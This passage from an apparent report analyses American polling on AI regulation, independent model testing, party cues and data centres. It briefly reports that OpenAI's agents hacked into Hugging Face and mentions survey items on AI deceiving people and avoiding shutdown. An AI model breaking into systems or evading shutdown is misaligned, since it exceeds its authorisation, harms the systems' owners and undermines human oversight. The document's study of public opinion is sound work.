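The experiment's closest measure of support for independent testing is the effect of having firms rather than government develop the rules, but the two are only loosely related. The introduction described the choice as one between public regulation and "private self-regulation", so respondents could not choose an outside examiner instead. They also chose who would develop the rules, not who would check compliance. Americans' preference for government, which was less than three points, is therefore compatible with a strong preference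 for independent testers or with none. In the seven countries combined, the preference for government was 4.6 points for AI in policing and 3.4 for AI in warfare, but it disappeared for AI in the workplace.

Before the comparisons, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. After accounting for age, education, country and other characteristics, they found no significant link between agreement and trust in government. People with high trust scored 0.12 points higher on the seven-point scale than people with low trust. The margin of error allows for anything from a slightly negative difference to almost 0.3 points, so any real link is small. By comparison, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity.

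Trust in government seems to matter more for who people think should be in charge. People who trusted government more had a stronger preference for government over firms, while those who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference but still slightly favored government. These comparisons are less reliable than the main results because Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned them in advance. They also asked about trust only after people had spent nine rounds choosing between governments and firms, which could have affected the answers. Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who wants rules for AI but doesn't trust the government will probably not want the government to write them.

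### Whom people trust

Most Americans do not trust AI companies to look after safety on their own. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. Common Dreams reported another Demand Progress poll, of 2,257 likely voters, in which 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety".

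Yet Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that 54% of registered voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, slightly more than the 51% who said so of the federal government. This need not contradict the other polls, since people may hold a company responsible for its products precisely because they do not trust it.

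Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the clearest support for outsiders. Navigator is a progressive project that publishes message guidance for campaigns along with its polls. In October 2026, it asked people which three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the AI industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the UN, each got 21%. Another 17% trusted none of the options.

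Respondents chose independent experts far more often than any other option, but 52% left them out even though they could choose three. Excluding those who trusted nobody, about 58% chose them. That is modest confidence compared with the nearly nine in ten who supported outside review in Verasight's poll. Many supporters of review must either trust someone else to do it or have no tester in mind.

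Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, found a similar preference for scientists. The institute is a campaign group and had an interest in results that favoured outside control. When asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations highest, with technology companies fourth. The sources they trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists, but one in five respondents trusted nobody.

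In surveys from 2023 to 2025, American adults rated AI scientists worse overall than climate scientists or scientists in general, Dror Walter and his colleagues report in *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*. The surveys covered credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes and benefit to society. One item on prudence accounted for the difference, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences.

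This complaint is mainly about what AI scientists have made. Someone could think the scientists are honest and competent and still worry about the results of their work. This worry would not disqualify them as testers, and might even be a reason to have some of them test what others build. Walter and colleagues asked about AI scientists as a single group, while Bryson Gillette asked separately about researchers at universities, nonprofits and companies. A professor could therefore belong to a group rated poorly in one survey and well in the other.

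Views of AI scientists depend less on political ideology than views of climate scientists do, so for now, people in both parties may be able to treat an AI scientist's endorsement of a test as expert advice with little partisan meaning. Here too, people's opinion of the experts predicted little about their opinion of the policy, in this case federal funding of AI science. Their ideology also predicted little, and both were weaker predictors than in the other two fields.

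### Distrust of developers and fear of AI

In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked people to rate the risks and benefits of a range of hazards, and to say how much they knew about each one and how far they trusted the authorities in charge of it. When people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities saw less risk and more benefit, but trust made little difference when people knew a lot. Siegrist and Cvetkovich argue that people who cannot assess a danger themselves rely on those who manage it.

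If this holds for AI, people who distrust developers should find AI more dangerous, since few people know much about it. Lundgren and Tallberg's data fit that prediction. Across the seven countries, the correlation between trust in technology companies and perceived risk was −0.37, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. For trust in government, it was −0.26. These correlations are moderate and do not show which came first. Some people may distrust AI companies because they already think the companies' products are dangerous.

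The theory's more distinctive claim is that the link should weaken as people learn more. Bryson Gillette's survey offers some evidence on this, because it grouped people by how accurately they described what AI can already do. The least knowledgeable group trusted company executives and engineers on safety as much as university researchers, and more than the most knowledgeable group did. It was also less alarmed, with 48% considering possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 79% of the most knowledgeable group.

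That comparison is weaker than it looks. The knowledge score included whether AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so people who already thought AI was dangerous would tend to get more answers right. The survey also compares groups, so it cannot show whether trust and fear are more closely related within the less knowledgeable group, as Siegrist and Cvetkovich's finding implies. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions about AI, so they could test this by calculating the correlation separately for people who did well and people who did badly on them.

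The theory is less helpful in explaining support for regulation. The correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation was only 0.11. If trust in companies affected support solely by changing perceived risk, its correlation with support should have been about −0.04 (−0.37 × 0.11). The actual correlation was +0.04. Both values are close to zero, and the data mix differences between countries with differences between people, but there is no sign here that distrust of companies makes people want regulation in general.

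Distrust may matter more for particular safeguards. Gallup found that 30% of people who wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible. Quinnipiac's figures of 74% and 86% mean that at least 60% of the public both distrusted the companies' leaders and wanted independent standards.

It makes sense for people who distrust AI developers to want someone else to test the models, but they often distrust government, the most obvious alternative, too. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, trust in companies and trust in government had a correlation of 0.44. One might therefore expect people who doubt the developers to dismiss government tests as well.

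Even a tester that people only half trust can be useful. Suppose a citizen starts with a 50% belief that a new model is safe, and thinks a tester approves 90% of safe models and 60% of dangerous ones. By Bayes' rule, approval should raise her belief only to 60%, while rejection should lower it to 20%. She would be right to support the test mainly for its warnings and to take little comfort from a pass. Pollsters who ask only whether people want testing cannot distinguish her from someone who expects a pass to be conclusive.

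### Which experts count as independent

People may agree that independent experts should test AI without agreeing on who those experts are. Navigator defined them only as not being part of government or the AI industry, so respondents could have been thinking of a professor, a nonprofit such as METR or a commercial auditor.

Actual proposals are more specific. The NSA is part of the government, so it would not meet Navigator's definition. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would need a government licence, and under SB 1047 developers would have hired their own auditors. The voluntary agreement that AI companies reached with President Trump in September 2026 also includes third-party assessments. People who told pollsters they wanted independent review might object to several of these if they had imagined a university laboratory.

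Support for an international tester appears to depend partly on how it is described. International scientific organisations were among the most popular choices in Bryson Gillette's survey, but only 21% picked an international organisation in Navigator's, which gave a body run by the United Nations as its example. The surveys also used different lists and questions, so the label may not fully explain the gap. The Fox News poll found voters almost evenly split on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, with six in ten Democrats in favour and six in ten Republicans preferring to act alone. Choosing an international tester could therefore divide Democrats and Republicans over a measure that both support.

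The testers the public trusts most may also not be the ones most able to do the work. University researchers do well in polls on trust, but a company that controls access to its model can keep them from testing it properly. The NSA might get better access but keep its findings secret. The people who know advanced models best may have learned about them by working for a developer, which some citizens would see as a qualification and others as a conflict of interest.

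Despite this objection, support might hold if a bill named a tester. In Verasight's poll, 89% supported outside review, and 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk, which is a more drastic power. When AIPI's question specified a government board, support was 73%. Majorities evidently accept more than one kind of examiner, at least when they hear no arguments against the one proposed.

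People are much less sure when two sides disagree about safety. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe. Of those polled, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Some of the difference is because this question gave people an easy way to say they had no opinion, and the question on outside review apparently did not. Having no opinion was also reasonable, since they had no way of checking the model.

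## Party leaders and American opinion on AI safety, 2025 to 2026

For a long time, American politicians had no party line on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and on debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found that Republicans and Democrats often cooperated, partly because neither party had an established position. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, so the survey is weaker evidence of cooperation than the laws, which members of both parties helped to pass.

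In 2025 and 2026 the president, members of Congress and the heads of AI companies all took public positions on AI safety. Zaller's model predicts that a party's supporters will then follow its leaders, beginning with those who pay the most attention to politics. But if a party's leaders contradict one another, its supporters get no clear cue, and opinion may not divide along party lines.

### From the state-law ban to the midterms

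In May 2025, Republicans in Congress put a clause in a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate rejected the clause in July by 99 votes to 1, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account of the politics of AI. Almost every Republican senator voted against their own party's plan. That September, Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill for a temporary ban on state AI rules.

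Democratic leaders did not rush to oppose the ban that Republicans wanted. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that in December Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, avoided taking a position because the question had not reached "the leadership level yet". In a poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 56% of Democrats wanted him and the party's Senate leader to block the ban. They may not have needed a cue from Jeffries, since hearing that Republicans wanted the ban would have been enough to turn them against it.

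In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face. In September, leaders of major AI companies called for slower development, and 69% of Americans said in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that they had followed the news, The Straits Times reported. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed calls for more regulation, arguing that the United States had to keep its lead over China. He also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

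On 29 September, Trump announced a voluntary accord with six AI companies. They agreed to work with "independent auditors", but Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the accord states no consequences for companies that do not comply. On 3 November, Democrats won control of Congress.

Republicans who followed the issue would have known that Trump opposed slowing AI down. His view of outside testing was less clear, because he had rejected regulation and then signed an agreement that included audits.

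### The same questions, asked again

Three pollsters have each asked Americans similar questions about AI more than once and published the results by party. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports Pew surveys on whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and published the results in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) and *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Navigator Research asked whether there should be more regulation. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports its first results, and Navigator published the second set in October 2026.

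| Share who said | Dates | Democrats | Republicans | Difference between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023, June 2025 | 46% → 51% | 59% → 50% | 13 → 1 |
| The government had done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026, June–July 2026 | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% | 24 → 22 |
| There should be more regulation of AI | December 2025, October 2026 | 63% → 74% | 59% → 61% | 4 → 13 |

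Republicans' and Democrats' levels of concern about AI converged. Republicans were the more worried party while Joe Biden was president, but had become less worried by the time Trump returned to office. They may have been taking cues from party leaders, or may simply have had more trust in the people in charge. These explanations fit the Democrats less well. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, under a president of their own party, and then to 51% in 2025. ChatGPT came out between 2021 and 2023 and is a likelier cause of the increase over those years.

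In Annenberg's surveys the difference between the parties hardly changed. But the second survey ended on 19 July, too early to show much reaction to the Hugging Face breach and well before Trump and the companies disagreed in public about slowing down.

Only Navigator's figures cover that disagreement, and they show the parties moving apart. Nearly all the change came from Democrats, whose support for regulation rose by eleven points, while Republican support did not fall. If each survey included about 400 supporters of each party, a rise that large is unlikely to be chance, but the nine-point widening of the gap between the parties could conceivably be. Democrats may have reacted against Trump, or they may have reacted more strongly than Republicans to the same incidents.

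Joining these series would be a mistake. Annenberg began interviewing ten weeks after Navigator's first poll and found a difference of 24 points where Navigator had found four. American opinion surely did not split that fast. Annenberg asked whether "the government" had done too little, and in early 2026 that was partly a question about how well Trump was doing his job. Republicans who wanted more rules might have hesitated to say that their own president had done too little.

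Two other October polls support Navigator's figure for Republicans. Reuters and Ipsos interviewed registered voters in the days after the accord and found that 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats favoured stricter government regulation. A week later, the University of Georgia asked likely Georgia voters whether the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave companies to regulate themselves. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026), 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats said yes. These two polls asked different questions of different voters, so the identical Republican figures are a coincidence, but three such similar results make it hard to argue that Trump had turned his party against regulation.

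Most of these Republicans did not seem to hold their disagreement against Trump, either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, only a third of Republicans said the administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all. So at least 28% of Republicans, nearly half of those who wanted stricter regulation, did not make that criticism. Some may not have known that Trump had dismissed calls for regulation. Others may have thought he was taking the risks seriously in his own way, through the accord.

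### Slowing down and staying ahead of China

The heads of AI companies did not create the public's wish for a slower pace. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The institute favours caution, but pollsters with no such interest have found similar results. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that in January 2026, six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly and 6% thought it was moving too slowly.

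By September the companies' calls for a slowdown were in the news, and 55% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said a slowdown would be a good thing. The question is too different from the one asked in 2023 to show that support fell. People who think AI is moving too fast may still doubt that a slowdown would work, or suspect the motives of a company that asks for one.

The most useful September poll for comparing the parties is the one the Associated Press and NORC conducted from the 24th to the 28th. In it, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Pointer reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast". A majority of Trump's own party therefore disagreed with him about the pace, though a much smaller majority than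 among Democrats.

A CBS News and YouGov poll from the previous week found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it completely. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), views of AI did not closely follow age or party. A few days later, a Quinnipiac poll found 30% in favour of a stop, but the only stop it offered as an option was temporary.

Most people in the CBS poll also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. People can hold both views if they think the country can slow down and still beat China, but pollsters get different answers when they make people choose between the two.

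In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred "careful" AI development that managed the risks to rapid development that kept the country ahead of others such as China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The wording of the careful option did not mention that the United States might fall behind. But in a September 2026 poll, Politico asked whether slowing down and perhaps falling behind would be acceptable in order to reduce the risk. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Americans were split, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping a lead.

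Trump has used this argument against regulation, so his supporters in Politico's poll may be repeating a party cue. But Republicans were likely to care about competition with China anyway. In the AP-NORC poll, they were more likely than Democrats to call it and economic growth highly important, while Democrats were more likely to say this of the environment. Trump may have chosen the argument because his voters already believed it. Zaller later accepted that politicians often do this, and a poll taken after the politician has spoken cannot show whether his supporters already held the view.

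### Who should regulate, and with which allies

Republicans and Democrats differ more about which regulator to trust than about whether AI needs one. In a Pew survey of March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Anderson and Bishop point out that Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country.

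Three months later, 52% of Republicans, 30% of Democrats and 25% of independents were confident that the government could properly regulate AI, according to Fox News' *Voter sentiment on AI improves, but skepticism remains*. When Fox repeated the question in January 2026, supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were the most confident group it reported, at 57%.

Trump's supporters had the most faith in the government as a regulator, even though he opposed regulation. Some of them may have taken regulating AI "properly" to mean regulating it lightly, and others may have been expressing confidence in Trump. Democrats wanted rules more than Trump's supporters did, but had less trust in the people who would enforce them.

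If trust depends on who is president, it should shift from one party's supporters to the other's when the presidency changes party, as acceptance of NSA surveillance did between Bush and Obama. Fox says that overall confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI has been largely stable since 2023, but it could have stayed stable even if Democrats lost confidence while Republicans gained it. The 2023 answers by party would show whether this happened, and would be a simple test of how long a Democrat's distrust of, say, the NSA as an examiner is likely to last.

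In a May 2026 poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Fox News, 2026). But most Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries, while most Republicans preferred to act alone.

Two months later, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that large majorities in both parties supported working with other nations on treaties to regulate large-scale AI programs. The program's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. In nearly all of them, at least two thirds of Republicans and of Democrats supported each proposal in the report.

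Fox's question presented independence as an alternative to coordination, and independence probably appealed to Republicans on principle. The Maryland question described something the treaty would do. Republicans may dislike international control in general and still accept a particular agreement, much as many people supported the Iran deal once a pollster had explained what each side would give up.

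The Maryland series is a poor guide to how often the parties agree, because its organisers mostly picked policies that majorities in both parties had already supported in earlier national surveys. The test the organisers asked about would apply to programs that make decisions about matters such as loans, hiring and insurance claims. It would check for bias and weak data protection, not for catastrophic capabilities. Nationally, 82% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were in favour. Voters may want a similar test for models that could help with a biological weapon, but this survey does not show whether they do.

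### When Trump is on both sides

The polls show that many Republicans disagree with Trump about AI. An experiment on other policies suggests that many of them would change their answer if an interviewer first reminded them of his position, but the polls do not show whether they would.

In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope used Trump's statements to separate loyalty to a party from belief in its principles. Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on the same issues, so they could attribute either position to him without inventing a statement. They asked people about policies such as raising the minimum wage. They told one random group that Trump supported the liberal position and another that he supported the conservative one, and told a comparison group nothing about his views.

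Many Republicans followed Trump whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. The most likely to follow him were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics and people who called themselves conservatives. The self-described conservatives are the most surprising group, because a conservative who cared mainly about principles should have resisted the liberal cue. Zaller's second axiom predicts the result for people who knew little about politics, since they are less likely to notice that a cue conflicts with their other views.

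Trump has made a similar pair of statements on AI. Researchers could tell some Republicans that he has dismissed calls for regulation and others that he signed an accord under which outside auditors assess AI systems, then ask them all about a law making such audits compulsory. Barber and Pope's results suggest that the first cue would lower support and the second might raise it. The effects could be larger than on the minimum wage because fewer people have a settled view of AI audits, or smaller if Republicans now know AI mainly as a threat to their jobs.

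None of the polls or experiments described here measured how much support for an AI safety test would change if people heard that Trump, or the Democrats, were behind it. Mitts and Raviv varied who was speaking, but the speakers did not discuss safety tests, and the politicians in Battiston and colleagues' three-country experiment were imaginary.

In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. The centre stresses that this 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey, and that people were unusually likely to say the two would have done about the same. The gap was still nearly three times as large as the 24-point gap, in the same survey, on whether the government had done too little. The comparison is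 loose, because one question was about politicians and the other about policy, but it suggests that people who agree on regulation could quickly disagree about a bill associated with a president.

### Data centres, where Trump was clear

Trump made clear to his supporters that he favoured data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. He told Americans that they should go without one if they wanted to live in "squalor", according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The article's August survey of 1,000 adults found that 52% of Republicans, 67% of independents and 76% of Democrats opposed having data centres built in their communities. Annenberg's summer survey found that 54% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats opposed new ones in their area. Overall public opposition had risen from 49% to 61% in four months, while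 opinion on regulation stayed the same.

In some polls, fewer than half of Republicans opposed data centres. In a July Politico poll, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 33% of Trump voters and 53% of Harris voters opposed having one within three miles of their home. The poll also found that opposition was growing faster among Democrats. When asked about building more data centres for AI in general, 47% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats in Georgia were opposed. Trump may well have persuaded some Republicans, or Democrats may have reacted against him. But he did not persuade all his supporters, and as the election approached, many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted construction.

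Republicans who ignore the president on data centres might still follow him on safety tests. People have less need of a president's opinion on a local data centre because they can hear the noise, read their electricity bill and ask whether the reservoir is low. Annenberg found that people who used AI a lot were less negative about its effect on the country than people who never used it, but about as opposed to a local data centre. People have no comparable way to judge whether the NSA's examiners would find a dangerous capability, so a president's cue might matter much more on safety tests.

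The 2026 midterm elections are weaker evidence about opinion on AI safety than some accounts suggest. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports the network's exit polls, in which more than half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote. Most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted Republican. Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit data centres, by The Conversation's count. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to zoning rules. Cato is a libertarian think tank that generally opposes such limits, but this objection is easy to check and seems fair.

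The Conversation reported that people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. Opposition to data centres may have won Democrats some votes. People who had already turned against Trump may also have taken up an issue on which he was unpopular. None of these post-election results measures how many voters wanted models tested before release.

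### Why the parties have not divided further

The Hugging Face breach cannot have caused the agreement between the parties, because Republicans and Democrats had both wanted more regulation before it happened. The breach was easy to understand and not obviously partisan. By October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, with majorities in both parties, in a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. But the breach did not clearly make people more afraid of the worst outcomes. In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, about the same share as in August 2025.

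Incidents may instead have made AI seem more urgent. Navigator Research asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who picked AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026 and 21% in October. The election campaign was also at its height in those last two months, with many advertisements about data centres, so the breach can't explain all of the increase. Even in October, far more people picked the cost of living (61%).

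Worries about AI taking jobs are widespread, and people can have them without a politician's help. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 60% who said this of illegal immigration. CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. But worries about jobs also differ by party. In Annenberg's spring survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or working hours to AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which beliefs about AI's economic effects correlated with political preferences. People who felt threatened wanted to stop job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt. Fear for jobs can lead people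 to agree that something must be done but disagree about what, and neither remedy involves testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

Mixed signals from party leaders explain more of American opinion on AI safety. Republican voters could follow Trump, who dismissed regulation, or the Republican senators who voted to let states regulate AI. Steve Bannon, a right-wing ally of Trump, called for federal action on AI, and so did the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. The Republicans Lawler and Obernolte each sponsored a testing bill with a Democrat. Democratic voters had little to follow in 2025, when Jeffries would not commit to a position. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better at handling AI, and roughly three in ten thought neither was. People who don't see AI as their party's issue have less reason to defend a party position on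 it.

General questions probably also hide some disagreement. When a pollster asks about "regulation", a Democrat may think of inequality and a Republican of hackers, and the pollster will record that they agree. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans rated increased inequality a high risk, a difference of 30 points. The difference was 16 points for human extinction and 13 for people losing the ability to make their own decisions. This fits the argument of Jacobson and colleagues that a new issue becomes partisan when people attach it to one the parties already fight over.

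But vagueness cannot be the whole explanation, since the Maryland survey described particular measures and people in both parties still approved. Its questions did not name a sponsor for those measures. The parties differed most when pollsters asked people to compare Trump with Harris, and they also differed clearly on trust in the federal government, which Trump runs.

According to an article in The Conversation, Democrats now have an electoral reason to put AI regulation on the agenda of the new Congress. If they pass a bill requiring AI testing and Trump vetoes it, his veto will give Republicans the clear cue they have so far lacked.

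## Whether findings from other security policies apply to AI

Nobody has measured how support for an AI safety test changes when people hear that a party backs it or that scientists doubt it, so any prediction has to rely on results from other policies. Whether those results carry over to AI is a question of external validity. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit 2010) quotes a textbook that defines this as whether a causal relationship holds "over variations in persons, settings, treatments, and outcomes".

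In Pew's 2013 surveillance experiment, adding the words "with court approval" raised support for data collection by 12 points. A campaigner who hopes that "with an independent auditor's approval" would reassure voters as much about an AI model is assuming that her voters resemble Pew's respondents and that an auditor reassures people as much as a court does. She is also assuming that answers to a pollster predict the outcome she cares about, such as votes, and that people in 2026 react as they did just after Snowden's leaks.

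Differences between people are the easiest to correct for. Suppose the phrase adds 16 points among graduates and 8 among everyone else. A survey in which half the respondents are graduates will find an average effect of 12 points, and a researcher can reweight the results to estimate an effect of 10 points in a population where a quarter are graduates. She cannot correct for circumstances in the same way. All of Pew's respondents answered in July 2013, so reweighting the sample cannot show how they would have answered after AI agents had broken into a real company.

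The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size. A campaigner who predicts that auditors will reassure people will be right about the direction even if the effect is two points rather than 12.

### The same message on nine issues

Expert and party cues can have very different effects from one issue to the next, even in the same survey. Guisinger and Saunders asked about 2,000 Americans nine foreign policy questions in 2012. For each question, one random group read only background information. Three other groups also read the same recommendation, attributed to experts in general, Democratic experts or Republican experts.

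For three of the issues, the table gives the share who agreed with the experts without reading the recommendation, and the percentage-point change after each version. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant even at the 10% level.

| Experts' recommendation | Respondents | Agreed without reading it | Experts in general | Own party's experts | Other party's experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
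| Do not retaliate over China's currency policy | Democrats | 13% | +23 | +16 | +12 |
| | Republicans | 8% | +16 | +20 | +18 |
| Use the World Trade Organization more to settle disputes | Democrats | 19% | +16 | +20 | +4* |
| | Republicans | 13% | +23 | +34 | +23 |
| Limit greenhouse gases through "cap and trade" | Democrats | 58% | +1* | 0* | −11 |
| | Republicans | 18% | 0* | +11 | 0* |

Guisinger and Saunders explain the pattern by how many people already agreed with the experts and how far apart the parties were before anyone read the message. On Chinese currency and the World Trade Organization, few people agreed with the experts and the parties were close, so almost any expert could persuade people. On cap and trade, the parties were 40 points apart and experts in general persuaded nobody. Democrats turned against the policy, which their own party favoured, when they heard that Republican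 economists supported it. Air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme also divided the parties, and the only message with a clear effect was that Republican experts opposed the strikes, which lowered Republican support by 14 points.

Only those two issues were strongly divided, which is little basis for a general rule, and no group heard from experts who disagreed. Still, the explanation suggests that experts who say outside review of powerful AI models would fail could change more minds than experts who praise it, because nearly nine in ten Americans already favour such review. Similarly, most people in the 2012 survey already wanted the military to depend less on fossil fuels, and no version of the experts' message clearly raised support. People in both parties might listen to experts who criticise outside review, as long as the parties stay fairly close on testing.

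Opinion on Syria is a reason for caution. More than 80% of people did not share the experts' support for intervention, and supporters of the two parties held similar views, yet the experts' messages had little effect. When Guisinger and Saunders repeated the question during the chemical weapons crisis of August 2013, the effect was close to zero. They suggest that people were tired of war after Iraq and Afghanistan. A majority can therefore be firm without being partisan, and nobody knows whether the majority that supports AI testing is firm.

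The effect of party cues also varies by issue. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, reanalysed earlier data and ran a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. He estimates that the choice of issue alone produces one third to two thirds as much variation as there is among published studies. Suppose, for illustration, that party cues change opinion by eight points on average and that study results typically differ from this average by six points. The issue alone would then account for typical differences of two to four points. If it were four points, the effect on a new issue could easily be anywhere from zero to 16 points. Barber and Pope's finding that many Republicans followed Trump on issues such as the minimum wage is therefore a poor basis for predicting how many would follow him on AI audits.

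### Information that people cannot judge

*Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) tested whether people ignore what they know about a policy once they hear where their party stands. In its two experiments, information about the policy affected attitudes at least as much as party cues did.

Later experiments support him. The political scientists Chong and Mullinix compared party cues on policies with and without a clear ideological meaning. In an account published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2019), they report that Democrats followed their party whether it favored sales taxes or income taxes, but stopped once they learned that sales taxes are regressive, taking a larger share of income from poorer people. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which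 policy information weakened the effect of party cues, but making people think harder did not.

A Democrat who believes that sales taxes hit the poor hardest can immediately see why she might object to one. If she were told that audits find 60% of dangerous capabilities in AI models, she would not know what to conclude, because she cannot check the figure and doesn't know whether 60% is good. In 1984, people who heard that a missile defence would stop 90% of an attack treated this as a reason for doubt.

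How much information about a measure's effectiveness persuades people depends on how much they trust its source. In an experiment, the source is usually a researcher, and nobody contradicts the information. In Congress, each party would bring its own witness with its own figure, and a voter who believed her party's witness would still be following a party cue. In 2015, for example, Democrats were far more confident than Republicans that inspectors could monitor the Iran nuclear deal.

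Bullock's result should hold for the parts of an AI bill that people can judge, such as the length of the delay, who pays the auditor, and whether a company can release a model that fails. It may hold for judgments about whether the tests work only if both parties accept the same facts. Researchers could test this by telling one random group the length of the delay and another the share of dangers that testers find, each with and without a party cue. Half of each group would also hear someone dispute the figure. If information about effectiveness weakened the effect of party cues only when nobody disputed it, we could not rely on Bullock's finding in a real debate about AI, where the parties may dispute whether the tests work.

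### A warning in a survey and in the news

Effects may also shrink outside the survey. Barabas and Jerit studied this in 2007, when the trustees of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, were about to report on its finances. In March, two polling firms gave random groups a short passage saying that Medicare's trust fund would run out in 2018 and that the fund for Social Security, the public pension programme, would last until 2040. On 23 April the trustees published their report, which contained much the same news and triggered the first funding warning in Medicare's history. Barabas and Jerit found 54 newspaper and television stories about it. The firms then repeated their questions, one with the same people and the other with a new sample.

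The last column of the table compares the change among people likely to have seen the news with the change among everyone else. For Polimetrix, the first group was people whose main news source had carried the facts. Knowledge Networks had not asked about news sources, so Barabas and Jerit used people with a college degree instead.

| Firm and answer | Without → with the passage | Before → after the news, whole comparison group | Extra change among those likely to have seen the news |
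|---|---|---|---|
| Polimetrix: Medicare will run out first | 47% → 61% | 47% → 45% | +13 |
| Polimetrix: Medicare is in crisis | 29% → 40% | 29% → 29% | +8 |
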